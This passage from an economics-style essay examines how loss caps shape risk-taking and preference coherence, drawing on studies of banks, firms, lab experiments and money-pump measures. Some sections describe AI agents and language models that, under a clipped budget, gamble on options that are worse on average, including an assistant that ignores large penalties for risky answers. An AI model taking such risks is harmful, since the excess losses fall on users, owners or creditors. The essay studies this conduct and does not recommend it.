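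Studies of share prices disagree too. Calomiris and Wilson (2004) studied about 40 publicly traded New York City banks between 1929 and 1933. Aldunate and colleagues report that the value of bank assets fluctuated less under limited liability, which suggests that banks with limited liability took less risk. Esty (1998) found the reverse among 84 traded banks in California, Illinois and Missouri earlier in the century. Both samples are small, and banks with traded shares were not typical of the thousands of small rural banks that failed in the Depression.

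Some of the apparent evidence against double liability treats a bank's borrowing as a measure of its recklessness. Bodenhorn (2015), in *Double Liability at Early American Banks*, found that leverage (assets relative to capital) rose by about 25 percentage points at banks in New York and Rhode Island after those states adopted double liability. He attributes the rise to the value of the shareholders' pledge to cover losses beyond their investment. Suppose a bank has $100,000 of capital and $300,000 of assets, or $3 of assets for every dollar of capital. If creditors value the new pledge at $25,000, they have $125,000 of protection, and the bank can expand to $375,000 of assets without leaving them worse protected. Its measured leverage rises from 3 to 3.75, but the ratio of assets to total protection is still 3.

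The shareholders' pledge under double liability was worth less than its face value because some couldn't or wouldn't pay. In failures for which records survive, receivers collected about half of what they demanded. Leverage can therefore rise under double liability without banks becoming less prudent. Failures are a better guide to risk-taking, although they reveal it only afterwards.

### Whether safer depositors watched less closely

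Double liability gave shareholders more to lose if their bank failed, but it may also have given depositors less reason to watch the bank. Before federal deposit insurance began in 1934, depositors could lose their savings in a failure, so they had a reason to withdraw their money at the first bad sign. The risk of withdrawals gave bankers a reason to be careful. But the more shareholders had to pay after a failure, the less depositors stood to lose. *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) models both effects. In the model, double liability always makes depositors slower to withdraw, but banks may take more or less risk depending on which effect is larger.

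The researchers tested the model on banks in New York, where state-chartered banks had double liability, and New Jersey, where they had single liability. Every bank in the sample belonged to the Federal Reserve System and followed the same federal rules on capital and reserves. Within each state, the researchers compared state-chartered banks with national banks, then compared the two differences. This removes the effects of anything that affected all banks in one state, and of any difference between the two charter types that was the same in both states.

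Anderson and colleagues found no significant difference between single- and double-liability banks in how much cash or capital they held between December 1925 and June 1929. If anything, double-liability banks held slightly less of both. During the Depression, single-liability banks lost deposits faster than double-liability banks, by 2.75 percentage points every six months. The typical bank's deposits were shrinking by 2.79% over the same interval. Single-liability banks were also paying depositors higher interest, so they do not seem to have been driving the money away. Anderson and colleagues conclude that depositors with less protection were more alert, and that weaker market discipline may have offset what double liability gained by making shareholders careful.

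Aldunate and colleagues observed similar withdrawals but explain them differently. In their data, single-liability banks failed more often, so depositors may have been leaving because those banks were in worse condition. They add that withdrawal figures leave out the worst cases because they cover only banks that were still open.

Neither side found a difference in the risk visible on banks' balance sheets before the Depression. They disagree about risks that the balance sheets did not reveal. Those risks became apparent only when banks got into trouble, so failure records are stronger evidence here than cash and capital ratios. The higher interest rates and larger withdrawals at single-liability banks could reflect either weaker protection for depositors or worse loans.

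The comparison of failures measures the combined effect of shareholders' greater caution and any drop in depositors' monitoring. If depositors did monitor less, the shareholders' caution must have more than made up for it in the banks that Aldunate and colleagues studied. Double liability might have prevented even more failures if depositors had stayed as watchful as before.

### Firms and banks close to failure

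An owner whose company is nearly insolvent has the least to lose from a gamble, so risk-shifting should be easiest to find in such companies. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, looked for it in the US oil and gas industry, where companies report risky and safe investment separately. Exploratory wells, which look for new fields or reservoirs, found nothing 26% of the time, compared with 4% for wells in areas already known to produce. But in 13% of company-years, the new reserves were worth at least ten times what the company had spent on exploring. A company could drill a well within a few months, soon enough for a large discovery to rescue it from insolvency.

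The 184 companies in a January 2015 draft by Gilje did not take more investment risk when they were deep in debt or close to bankruptcy. Between 1997 and 2010, they put an average of 32% of their investment into exploration and other high-risk spending. That share was 21.6% lower in the quarter of company-years with the most debt, and it also fell in the years before a bankruptcy.

Perhaps companies planning safe investments find it easier to borrow. To check, Gilje used the falls in energy prices in 1998 and 2008, which hurt some companies much more than others because they owned different mixes of oil and gas. He compared companies that had similar debts beforehand. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% in the hardest-hit group and from 4% to 18% in the comparison group. The hardest-hit companies cut risky investment more.

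Lenders seem to have contributed to the reduction, which was greatest among companies with bank loans, short-term debt or strict financial conditions in their loan agreements. None of those agreements directly limited exploration. But a company that breaks a financial condition, or must soon renew its loan, needs its bank's goodwill, which gives the bank some influence over decisions the agreement doesn't cover.

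*In the Path of the Storm* (Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa, 2019), a study of US industrial firms after hurricanes, fits this explanation. Moderately distressed firms responded by investing in riskier and less valuable lines of business. Highly distressed firms may well have the strongest temptation to do this, but they did not, because they had broken the conditions of their loans and their creditors had taken more control.

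The earlier studies Gilje cites also disagree. Andrade and Kaplan (1998) found no unusually risky investments among 31 distressed firms, and Rauh (2009) found that firms took less risk with their pension funds as their finances worsened. But Eisdorfer (2008) found that distressed firms invested more when conditions became more volatile, as an owner with an option-like stake might.

Gambling should be easier to find among banks, because deposit insurance removes much of depositors' reason to restrain them. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020), in *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, examined US banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, periods that each included a banking crisis. They classed a bank as distressed in any quarter when it was in the worst tenth on both its capital relative to its assets and an estimate of how close it was to default. Between 3% and 4% of bank-quarters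 met this definition, and the distressed banks were far more likely than others to fail within three years.

In the following year, distressed banks generally became safer. Their ratio of capital to assets rose by about 0.8 percentage points outside crises and by less during them. They closed branches, cut dividends and raised new capital. Their earnings became steadier and fewer of their loans were in default. They also lent less to their own executives, whereas managers trying to extract money from a failing bank would be expected to lend themselves more. In the 2019 version, *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, Ben-David and colleagues note that banks reduced their debts to a similar extent in both periods despite large differences in regulation, so regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

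Banks that gambled and lost quickly might have dropped out of the data before they could be observed. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis over a single quarter, when fewer banks would have disappeared, and got similar results. When they looked separately at banks that went on to fail, they found that those banks also shrank their assets and workforces. These banks' debts rose sharply relative to their assets, but this was because they suffered large losses and mostly raised no new capital.

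These results count against the idea that distressed owners usually gamble, but they do not show that the cap had no effect. Ben-David and colleagues point out that an average can hide some banks that did gamble, that banks may have taken unobserved risks, and that they might have reduced risk even further without the cap's protection. Regulators, lenders and managers' fear of losing their jobs can make a troubled bank more cautious even while limited liability encourages its owners to take risks. Only a comparison of similar banks with different caps can isolate the effect of limited liability, and the Depression and New England studies suggest that it was considerable.

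### More failures under the lower cap

Most of the distressed banks in the Depression study either closed permanently or were bought by another bank. This happened to about 24% of double-liability banks, compared with about 33% of single-liability banks. Being bought usually amounted to failure in these years. In 84% of the acquisitions with usable records, the combined bank had to write down its capital.

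Single liability limited shareholders' losses in each of these failures but not the bank's own losses, and a bank still failed once its assets fell too far below its debts. A legal limit on owners' losses need not reduce the number of failures, and among these banks it appears to have increased it. Grossman's figures for 1930 suggest the opposite effect, so the size and even the direction of the effect in a crisis remain open to some dispute.

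## Why a reckless agent can still be a coherent one

Many of the single-liability banks that failed in the Depression may have lent recklessly, but that would not mean their owners had incoherent preferences. The owners would have been imprudent, because a prudent decision-maker gives full weight to possible losses, including those that would fall on others. The courier agent, by contrast, is incoherent because its preferences run in a circle, and this could be true even if it were timid about every late parcel.

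### An agent with something to fall back on

In *Outside options and risk attitude*, Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) study an agent who sees how a choice turned out and can then swap the result for an outside option, such as bankruptcy, public health care or a new occupation. The agent swaps if the outside option is worth more, so a result worth v counts as max(v, k), where k is the value of the outside option. If k is uncertain, the agent averages max(v, k) over its possible values.

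Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the money they end up with. They can choose between $36 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The fallback is worth $16, which has a utility of 4.

| | Utility of $0 | Utility of $36 | Utility of $100 | Even chance of $0 or $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 0 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Fallback available half the time | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
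| Fallback always available | 4 | 6 | 10 | 7 |

Without the fallback, this person takes the $36. The two options are equally good if the fallback is available half the time, and the gamble is better if it is available more often. But each row contains a single consistent set of utilities, so the person in the bottom row, who takes more risk than the one in the top row, is no easier to exploit through a cycle of trades.

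Curello and colleagues prove that choices made with a fallback still satisfy expected utility theory, with the adjusted utilities in place of the original ones. They also prove that a fallback always makes the agent less risk-averse, meaning that an agent that would choose a gamble over a sure thing without a fallback will also choose it with one. Other changes in circumstances, such as uncertainty about future income, can make people either more or less willing to gamble.

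The converse of the theorem also holds, because a suitable fallback could explain any reduction in risk-aversion. An observer who sees only an agent's choices therefore can't tell whether it is naturally inclined to take risks or does so because its losses are capped. The observer can conclude only that the agent's underlying preferences are at least as risk-averse as its behavior. Risk-taking under a cap is no evidence that those preferences are exploitable. Evidence of that would be a cycle in the agent's choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, whatever the size of its bets.

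The model assumes that the value of the fallback does not depend on how the gamble turns out, but a government may rescue banks only when many of them fail together. A bank choosing between two loans with the same odds of the same losses would then prefer the one likely to fail when other banks' loans do. An observer who compared only the odds and the losses would think the bank was making a mistake if it paid extra for that loan. But the bank can give each loan a single score based on what it expects to end up with after any rescue, and preferences that follow a single score cannot form a cycle.

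When a fallback is certain to be available, a person can be indifferent to losing money. The person in the bottom row doesn't care whether the gamble leaves them with $0 or $10, since they will take the $16 either way. An owner whose company is sure to be insolvent likewise loses nothing if the company gives away another $2. A seller could run the courier scheme on that company for months, because the owner would have no reason to refuse. The company's accounts would look just like those of an exploited firm, but its lenders would be paying, and the owner's preferences would still be coherent.

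### A budget that can run out

The fallback model describes a single choice. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that makes a series of choices with a limited budget. Each outcome adds a reward R, positive or negative, to the budget b. If a loss is larger than the budget, the agent loses only what it has left and then has to stop. The reward it receives is therefore max(R, −b), which the paper calls the clipped reward.

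An action's value to the agent consists of the expected clipped reward in the current round and the expected reward from later rounds. The current reward favours risk because clipping removes the worst losses, while later rewards favour caution because an agent that has run out of money gets none of them.

The size of the budget and the number of rounds left determine which consideration matters more. If the budget is so large that no run of losses could exhaust it, neither matters, and the agent simply takes the action with the highest average reward. If the budget is small and many rounds remain, the agent will give up some reward now for even a slightly better chance of survival. If the budget is small and few rounds remain, the agent has little future to protect, so it gambles. Remaining rounds give the agent a reason to be careful, as future business does for the indebted company in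 the earlier example.

The simplest illustration is a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so it pays nothing on average. The agent starts with $1, and the game ends early if its money runs out. An agent that had to pay every loss in full would always choose silver.

Suppose there are three rounds. The best first move depends on what the agent would do later, so we start with the last round. An agent with B dollars, where B is no more than 10, finishes with B + 1 if it chooses silver. If it chooses gold, it finishes with B + 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of B/2 + 5. Gold is therefore better on average whenever the agent has less than $8.

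If the agent starts with silver, it has $2 and two rounds left. It can choose silver again and then gold, which turns $3 into $13 half the time, for an average of $6.50. Choosing gold and then silver gives the same average.

If the agent starts with gold, it is broke half the time. Otherwise it has $11 and two rounds left. Two silver coins would bring that to $13. If it chooses gold again instead, a win takes it to $21, and a final silver coin to $22. A loss takes it back to $1, and a final gold coin then leaves it with $5.50 on average. The second gamble is worth $13.75 on average, so the agent takes it. Since it reaches this point only half the time, starting with gold is worth $6.875 on average, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver.

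An agent that follows this plan goes broke five times in eight. If someone else had to cover the losses beyond its budget, the two would together finish with an average of $1.25, compared with a certain $4 from three silver coins. Jarne Ornia and colleagues remark that the behaviour seems irrational, because the agent picks the coin that is both riskier and worse on average. Its choices also change with its balance and the number of rounds left. But the agent always has the same aim, to finish with as much money as possible on average, so it can't be exploited by a money pump.

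With ten rounds, the agent starts with silver. Ten silver coins would bring it to $11 for certain. One golden coin followed by nine silver coins would bring it to $20, but only half the time, for an average of $10.

### What language models did with the coins

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models on the game. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the prompt, the researchers described the model as a rational player who wanted to maximise expected returns, and asked for its first move.

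In the ten-round game, all five models chose silver. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models chose gold when the prompt gave them as much time as they needed, and two of them, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked out the correct values for both starts. All three chose silver when the prompt told them to answer quickly and intuitively. The other two models also chose silver.

The researchers offer this as a sign that the behaviour occurs at all and leave a proper statistical study to later work. The prompt was also ambiguous, because it stated that play would stop if the money ran out but not that the player would be excused from paying the rest of a loss. GPT-4o counted the full $10, and on that reading silver is the right answer.

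A safe choice doesn't show that a model understood the game, either. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in the ten-round version, but its calculation ignored the cap. It put the expected gain from a golden start at $4.50. The correct figure is $9, which is still less than the $10 from ten silver coins.

With those reservations, the results give some reason to doubt that better reasoning brings more prudence. In the short game, the models gambled when they had the ability and the time to calculate, and played safe otherwise. Newer models reason much better than these five, so they would presumably find the gamble more easily. Removing only the agents that reason badly could therefore leave the gamblers in place.

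### Penalties larger than the budget

Punishing a reckless agent more heavily for bad outcomes may not work, as another of Jarne Ornia and colleagues' examples shows. An AI assistant is helping a user with limited patience. The assistant's budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation if it reaches zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give a very detailed one.

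| Action | Possible rewards | True average | Average after clipping, with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better on average. If its designer raises the worst penalty from 100 to 1,000, the true average of the detailed answer falls to −40.5, but the assistant still can't lose more than 10, so its own score for that answer stays at 9. A penalty deters the assistant only up to the size of its budget. In the last round, it would prefer the moderate answer only if its budget were more than 50.

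Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer should instead reward outcomes that never occur alongside the one to avoid. Here, only a request for more detail produces the +1 outcome, so a bonus of more than 8 on that outcome would stop the assistant from giving the detailed answer, but the assistant would then only ask questions. Steering it towards the moderate answer is harder. The only outcome that distinguishes the moderate answer from the detailed one is a mildly dissatisfied user, so the designer would have to reward the assistant for leaving the user mildly dissatisfied.

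The difficulty depends on the model's assumption that the designer can attach rewards to outcomes but not to actions. A designer who could see which answer the assistant gave could penalise the detailed one, provided that the penalty arrived before the assistant's budget ran out or took the form of a smaller reward for success. Another remedy is to make the assistant care about more rounds, but in this example it stops taking the risk only when its horizon is somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. Ten rounds of asking for more detail earn only as much as one successful answer.

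### Optimism when someone else pays

The agents in these models know the odds, but people usually have to estimate them. If a cap on losses distorted those estimates, it would cause errors as well as reward risk.

*Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard* (Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann, 2023) tested this with 286 participants in Berlin. In each round, an investor had €8 and saw a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds. An investment earned 75 cents per euro if the grid had more red dots than blue, and was lost if it had more blue. Investors didn't have time to count the dots, so they had to judge the chance of success before deciding how much to invest.

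In the capped versions, the investor bore only a quarter of any loss. The rest fell on either one other participant, who had no say in the decision, or a group of them. Investors saw grids with the same numbers of red dots in every version, but in different patterns, so they had equally good information but could not recognise a grid.

| Who bore the losses | Average share of the €8 invested | Average stated chance of success |
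|---|---|---|
| The investor alone | 29.1% | 44.8% |
| The investor (a quarter) and one other person | 43.2% | 49.9% |
| The investor (a quarter) and a group | 39.3% | 47.2% |

The rise in investment is unsurprising. A risk-neutral investor who bears the whole loss should invest only if the chance of success is above 57%. A selfish, risk-neutral investor who bears only a quarter of the loss should invest if that chance is above 25%. The change in the stated chances is harder to explain, because capping losses does not change the number of red dots.

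The true rate of success was 50%, so investors with capped losses were closer to the truth on average. This was because they were more hopeful about both losing and winning grids, not because they had become better at reading them. When one other person shared the loss, their average estimate rose from about 32% to 35% on the losing grids and from about 60% to 65% on the winning ones.

*Risk-Taking under Limited Liability* (Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann, 2021), an earlier version of the study, estimates that this optimism accounted for about a third of the rise in investment, or roughly 4 of the 12 points. Capped losses raised the stated chance of success by about 3.7 percentage points, after allowing for the grids and for differences between participants, and each extra point raised investment by about 1.1 points. The calculation assumes that the dots affected investment only by changing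 people's estimates.

The optimism seems to have arisen because losses could fall on someone else, not because they were capped. In some sessions, investors bore a quarter of their losses and nobody bore the rest. They invested about 11 percentage points more than investors with full liability, but their estimates were almost the same. The estimates rose, by about 4.5 points, only when a failure would harm another participant, and investment then rose by about 15 points. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues infer that people who want to take a risk at someone else's expense persuade themselves that the risk is small, because they also want to think well of themselves.

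When the experimenters told investors the exact chance of success, those who could harm someone else invested less than those who could not. Investors evidently cared about the other person, but when the chance of success was uncertain, they could talk themselves out of that concern.

This error can make someone exploitable in a way that gambling does not. Suppose a ticket pays €100 if a particular investment succeeds. An investor who puts the chance of success at 49.9% when someone else stands to lose would buy the ticket for €49. If they then became liable for the whole loss and lowered their estimate to 44.8%, they would sell the ticket back for €46, losing €3 whether or not the investment succeeded. Nobody offered such trades in the experiment, and a trader would need to deal with the same person before and after their liability changed. But an agent whose probability for an event depends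 on who pays for failure has inconsistent beliefs.

An earlier experiment, also in Berlin, found no such effect. In *Heads We Both Win, Tails Only You Lose*, Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa (2019) showed 130 participants price charts for unnamed German shares. Participants estimated the chance that each share would lose value over the next two years and decided how much of €10 to invest in it. In one half of the experiment, 65 of them acted as bankers, who invested a client's €10 and received half of any gain while the client bore any loss.

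The bankers' estimates did not differ significantly from those of people investing their own money on any of the six charts, but their investments did. On one chart, the median investment was 30% for people investing their own money and between 70% and 100% for bankers, depending on the order of the sessions. These bankers seem to have knowingly taken more risk, much like the agents in the formal models.

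Several differences could explain the disagreement. A shift of 4 or 5 percentage points is small compared with the spread of individual estimates, so 65 bankers with three charts each may have been too few to detect it. The dot experiment had about twice as many investors, who each made ten decisions under every rule. The other participants in the dot experiment could only lose, whereas the clients in the share experiment received half of any gains, so the bankers had less need to excuse the risks they took.

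*Motivated beliefs, social preferences, and limited liability in financial decision-making* (Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa, 2022), a later version with a new design, reports that investors who cared more about others were more optimistic when they had no liability. This fits the self-image explanation, since people who didn't mind harming a client would have no need to deceive themselves. An average across everyone can therefore hide the effect. On balance, the evidence favours a modest bias that depends on harm to others and on who is deciding. When the law limits liability, someone else normally bears the excess loss, so the conditions for this bias are common.

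### Less reason to find out

A cap might also cause mistakes by reducing the benefit of learning about risks. The company in the earlier example owes $80,000 and can choose a safe project worth $100,000 or a risky one equally likely to be worth $160,000 or $20,000. Suppose a consultant can find out in advance whether the risky project will succeed.

Without the consultant's report, a fully liable owner chooses the safe project and gets 20. With it, the owner takes the risky project for 80 if it is going to succeed and the safe one for 20 if it isn't, an average of 50, so the report is worth 30. An owner with limited liability would also average 50 with the report, but already expects 40 from taking the risky project without it, so the report is worth only 10. If the consultant charges 15, the fully liable owner buys the report, while the owner with limited liability takes the risky project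 without it.

Gemmi (2021), in *Rational Overoptimism and Limited Liability*, uses this effect to model lending booms. Firms and their banks can pay to learn about conditions in the whole economy or observe only their own. Limited liability makes the information less valuable, so they tend not to buy it. When productivity rises everywhere, an uninformed firm attributes much of its success to its own good fortune. It underestimates how much its competitors will expand and therefore how far prices will fall. It borrows too much, its bank charges too little for the risk, and more firms default than either expected.

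The firms in this model are too optimistic in every boom, yet they reason correctly from what they know. Gemmi compares this with a version in which everyone can observe the whole economy. Limited liability still encourages risk-taking there, but firms anticipate the competition, and booms make the economy safer. In the model, changing managers' pay so that they bear more of the losses would therefore lead them to take fewer risks even with the same beliefs, and would also make them more attentive.

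Gemmi's support for the model comes mainly from economic forecasts, which have tended to underestimate growth in booms and overestimate it in recessions. This suggests that people lacked information, but not that limited liability was the reason. A cap on losses can also make an owner more willing to pay for information. Suppose the risky project has only a one-in-four chance of success, and a cheaper report would, with equal probability, either raise that chance to one in two or rule success out. The fully liable owner would choose the safe project whatever the report contained, so would pay nothing for it. The protected owner would choose the risky project after good news and the safe one after bad, so would pay up to 10 for the report.

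An owner who has skipped the research still gives each event one probability and chooses consistently. A better-informed trader could expect to win money from the owner, but only by betting on what the owner does not know. Nobody can arrange a loss that is certain given the owner's own beliefs, as they could with the investor whose estimates change depending on who pays.

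## What a cap does to the pressure against bad policies

Losses can select against a policy only if they reach someone who can change or replace it. If a decision loses L and the owner's losses are capped at c, the owner bears min(L, c). Under a $200 cap, the owner bears all of a $150 loss but only a tenth of a $2,000 one.

### The loss that selection can act on

To find the average loss felt, count the loss one dollar at a time. The owner feels the first dollar if the loss is more than $0, the second if it is more than $1, and so on up to the cap. Adding up the chances of reaching each dollar gives the average. With slices much thinner than a dollar, the sum becomes an area:

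E[min(L, c)] = ∫₀ᶜ P(L > x) dx

The average loss is the area under the graph of the probability that the loss exceeds x. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of losing $100, a 10% chance of losing $400, and otherwise loses nothing. The probability of losing more than x is 60% when x is below $100, and 10% from there up to $400. Without a cap, the average loss is therefore $60 + $30 = $90. With a $200 cap, only the area up to $200 counts, so the decision-maker's average loss is $60 + $10 = $70.

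The selection gap between two policies, A and B, is the difference between their average felt losses:

G(c) = ∫₀ᶜ [P(L_A > x) − P(L_B > x)] dx

If the gap is positive, A costs its owner more, so selection works against A. Any part of a loss above the cap, c, doesn't affect the gap. Under a $200 cap, a policy that loses $200 once a year and one that loses $200,000 once a year therefore have a selection gap of zero.

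The formula applies when selection depends on average losses, for example when an owner compares two agents' accounts. An owner who reads the purchase log, or who dismisses any agent that reaches its limit, also uses information that the formula leaves out.

### Leaks, repairs and rare disasters

The courier agent loses $60 a month to its flaw. This never reaches its $200 limit, so the limit doesn't change the $60 selection gap between it and an agent without the flaw.

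Suppose the firm will use the agent for a single project, during which a faster seller could take $2,000 from the firm. Removing the flaw costs $500. Without a limit, the firm would pay $500 to save $2,000. With a limit of $200 for the project, the repair would save only $200, so the firm would leave the flaw alone.

A repair is worthwhile only if it costs less than the selection gap between the flawed policy and the repaired one. If the loss is certain and the repair eliminates it, this threshold is min(L, c), the smaller of the loss and the limit. In this example, the limit lowers the threshold from $2,000 to $200, so repairs priced between those figures are no longer worthwhile. The firm may be right not to pay for them, because if the limit actually stops the spending at $200, nobody loses the other $1,800. Under a legal limit, a creditor might lose it. A limit that renewed every month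 would raise the threshold again, since three months of $200 losses would cost more than the repair.

The flaw survives under the cap here only because removing it is expensive. If switching to a sound agent were free, the firm would save $200 by switching. Under any cap c above zero, a policy that is certain to lose some amount L still does worse than one that never loses, because min(L, c) is positive.

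But a cap can reverse the ranking of two policies that both lose money. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance each month of losing $10,000, while another loses $20 every month for certain. Their average losses are $100 and $20, so the second agent is better. Under a $500 monthly cap, the first agent's average capped loss is $5, compared with $20 for the second, so the first looks better. The two look equally good at a cap of $2,000, because 1% of $2,000 is $20.

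This reversal can happen only if one policy is less likely than the other to lose more than some small amount but more likely to lose more than some larger amount. If, for every x, A is at least as likely as B to lose more than x, then A's felt losses are at least as high as B's under every cap.

The next table compares three policies that each lose $100 a month on average. It gives the average loss that the owner feels.

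| Policy | No cap | $2,000 cap | $500 cap | $50 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses $100 for certain | $100 | $100 | $100 | $50 |
| 10% chance of losing $1,000 | $100 | $100 | $50 | $5 |
| 1% chance of losing $10,000 | $100 | $20 | $5 | $0.50 |

As the cap falls, it weakens the pressure against rare, large losses before it weakens the pressure against small, steady ones. This matters for the argument that caps protect incoherent agents, because a money pump usually produces small, steady losses, while a coherent gambler may lose nothing for years and then a great deal at once. A cap can therefore favour a reckless agent over an exploitable one. For example, an owner with a $500 cap would replace the agent that loses money steadily and keep the gambler.

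But incoherence can also cost a lot at once. The longer version of the Upfront Money Pump takes more than a million dollars in one payment. If an agent had a one in 10,000 chance each month of losing a million dollars to such a seller, its average loss would be $100 a month. A $200 cap on losses would reduce that to two cents, and the owner would have almost no reason to look for the flaw.

### Putting a price on incoherence

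Applying the formula to an incoherent agent requires estimating how much money its incoherence could cost it. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) shows how to calculate this from a record of prices and purchases.

Their example has two goods, A and B. In the first period A costs $1 and B costs $2, and a shopper buys one A and two B for $5. In the second period the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two A and one B, again for $5. Buying the same two baskets in the opposite order would have cost $4 each time. A trader who knew the shopper's plans could sell the shopper each basket at the current price while buying the other basket for $4. After two periods the trader would have bought and sold the same goods and would be $2 richer.

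With more periods, the trader could choose among many ways of reordering the purchases. Lanier and colleagues call the largest profit any reordering could yield the total money pump. They prove that if satisfaction adds up from one period to the next, this profit equals the smallest amount the shopper can have overspent, whatever the shopper's tastes. It also equals the least satisfaction the shopper can have wasted, measured in money.

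Lanier and colleagues also show that if prices and purchases follow a stable pattern, a trader who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs can eventually make as much per period as one who foresees every price and purchase. This average profit is the L that a cap would apply to if someone fully exploited the shopper.

Their standard is stricter than ordinary consistency. A shopper whose tastes depend on income can have consistent preferences and still give the trader a profit. Federico Echenique and colleagues introduced the older money pump index in 2011. It counts only cycles that no fixed ranking of the baskets could explain, and it expresses the trader's profit as a share of the money spent in the cycle.

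In *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, Kader (2026) calculated this index for 494 households from 26 weeks of recorded grocery purchases. Of these households, 396 had at least one such cycle. Among those 396, the average leak was about 6% of the money spent in a cycle. The leak was between 3.5% and 8% for the middle half and 28% for the worst household. Some households may just have changed their tastes or stocked up during a sale, which the index would also count as inconsistency.

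If someone could exploit all of an agent's purchases at this 6% rate, an agent that spent $1,000 a month would lose $60. A $200 cap on monthly losses would reduce the loss only if the agent spent more than about $3,300 a month. At this rate, a cap does little to protect an inconsistent buyer unless the cap is small compared with the buyer's spending.

Software may lose less money through inconsistent choices than people do. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites a 2023 experiment in which the language model GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. On average, ignoring differences of less than 0.3% of the budget was enough to remove every inconsistency. But two goods give a buyer far fewer chances to be inconsistent than the 375 in the grocery data.

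A person's probabilities can also guarantee them a loss, as with the investor who would buy a ticket for €49 and sell it back for €46. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees someone a loss a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for Dutch books against 15 language models. They asked each model, in separate conversations, how likely a share's next daily return was to fall within various ranges. They then calculated the largest guaranteed profit someone could make by betting at the model's stated odds.

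In one case, a model gave a 40% probability to a small fall in a share's price and 38.33% to a small rise, a total of 78.33%, but gave 81.67% to the event that one or the other would happen. At prices set by these probabilities, a trader could pay $78.33 for two tickets, one paying $100 after a small fall and the other paying $100 after a small rise, and sell a ticket paying $100 in either case for $81.67. The trader would keep $3.34 whatever the share price did.

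The stakes in these three bets total $300, so the guaranteed profit is about 1.1% of that. Across the 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with the worst score on a standard measure of forecasting error only about 10% higher than the best. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but the accuracy scores alone give little sign of how much coherence varied.

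Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant remarks also made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Its average leak grew when the person asking mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%, or that they felt optimistic about the share. A trader who could talk to the model before betting might be able to enlarge the leak. Nobody traded on these forecasts, so the profits measure incoherence rather than money lost.

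The amount an agent loses to a Dutch book depends on how much it is allowed to bet. *From Prompts to Posteriors* points out that multiplying every stake by the same number multiplies the sure loss by that number too.

For that reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test, while Andrews and Sarkar fix the total stake so they can compare the profits.

The same cap can therefore eliminate the selection gap or leave it unchanged, depending on the size of the bets. Suppose a trader places $100,000 of bets with each of the two models at the ends of the range. Without a cap, the more coherent model loses about $207 and the less coherent one about $19,940. Under a $200 cap, each model's owner loses $200, so the gap is zero. If the trader places only $500 of bets with each model, they lose about $1 and $100, and the cap has no effect on the gap.

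Andrews proposes using measures like these to test AI models and to penalise incoherence during training. The bets would be hypothetical, so a developer could measure the full loss from incoherence, including any part that a cap would otherwise hide. He adds that a model could pass every such test and still have terrible beliefs or goals.

### When chance hides the gap

Even a cost gap that the cap does not remove can take a long time to show up in the accounts. Suppose a firm compares the total costs of two agents, one of which leaks $60 a month. The difference between their costs also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of $200 a month. After n months, the leak has cost 60n dollars, while the typical effect of luck is about 200√n dollars in either direction. The leak is twice as large as that effect after about 44 months.

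The firm needs (2s/g)² months to notice the selection gap, where g is the gap and s is the standard deviation of the monthly difference, provided that one month's luck does not affect the next. A $30 gap would take about 178 months, or nearly 15 years. If a cap halves the gap but leaves s unchanged, the firm needs four times as long.

Comparing more copies of each agent helps, because their good and bad luck partly cancels out. A firm that ran each agent in 100 offices would collect 100 months of evidence on each agent every month. Similarly, natural selection reliably removes slightly harmful mutations from large populations but often fails to do so in small ones.

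Rare disasters are hard to detect even without a cap. The agent with a 1% monthly chance of losing $10,000 has an 89% chance of avoiding disaster for a year. If it does, it looks $240 cheaper than the agent that loses $20 every month. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is 70%, and a single disaster makes it the more expensive agent.

A $500 monthly cap doesn't change which agent looks cheaper after one year, because one disaster would still cost more than the steady agent's $240. After ten years, the cap makes a large difference. The steady agent has then cost $2,400, so the risky one looks worse only if it has had at least five disasters, and the chance of that is less than 1%. A patient firm would probably have discovered the risk without the cap, but waiting helps little with it.

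Economists disagree about how quickly financial markets drive out investors who make mistakes. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) models an economy in which some investors are wrong about the average rate of growth. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones are eventually driven out, but with realistic figures the process is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, a mistaken investor may come to dominate the market.

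That model has a single risky asset to be wrong about.

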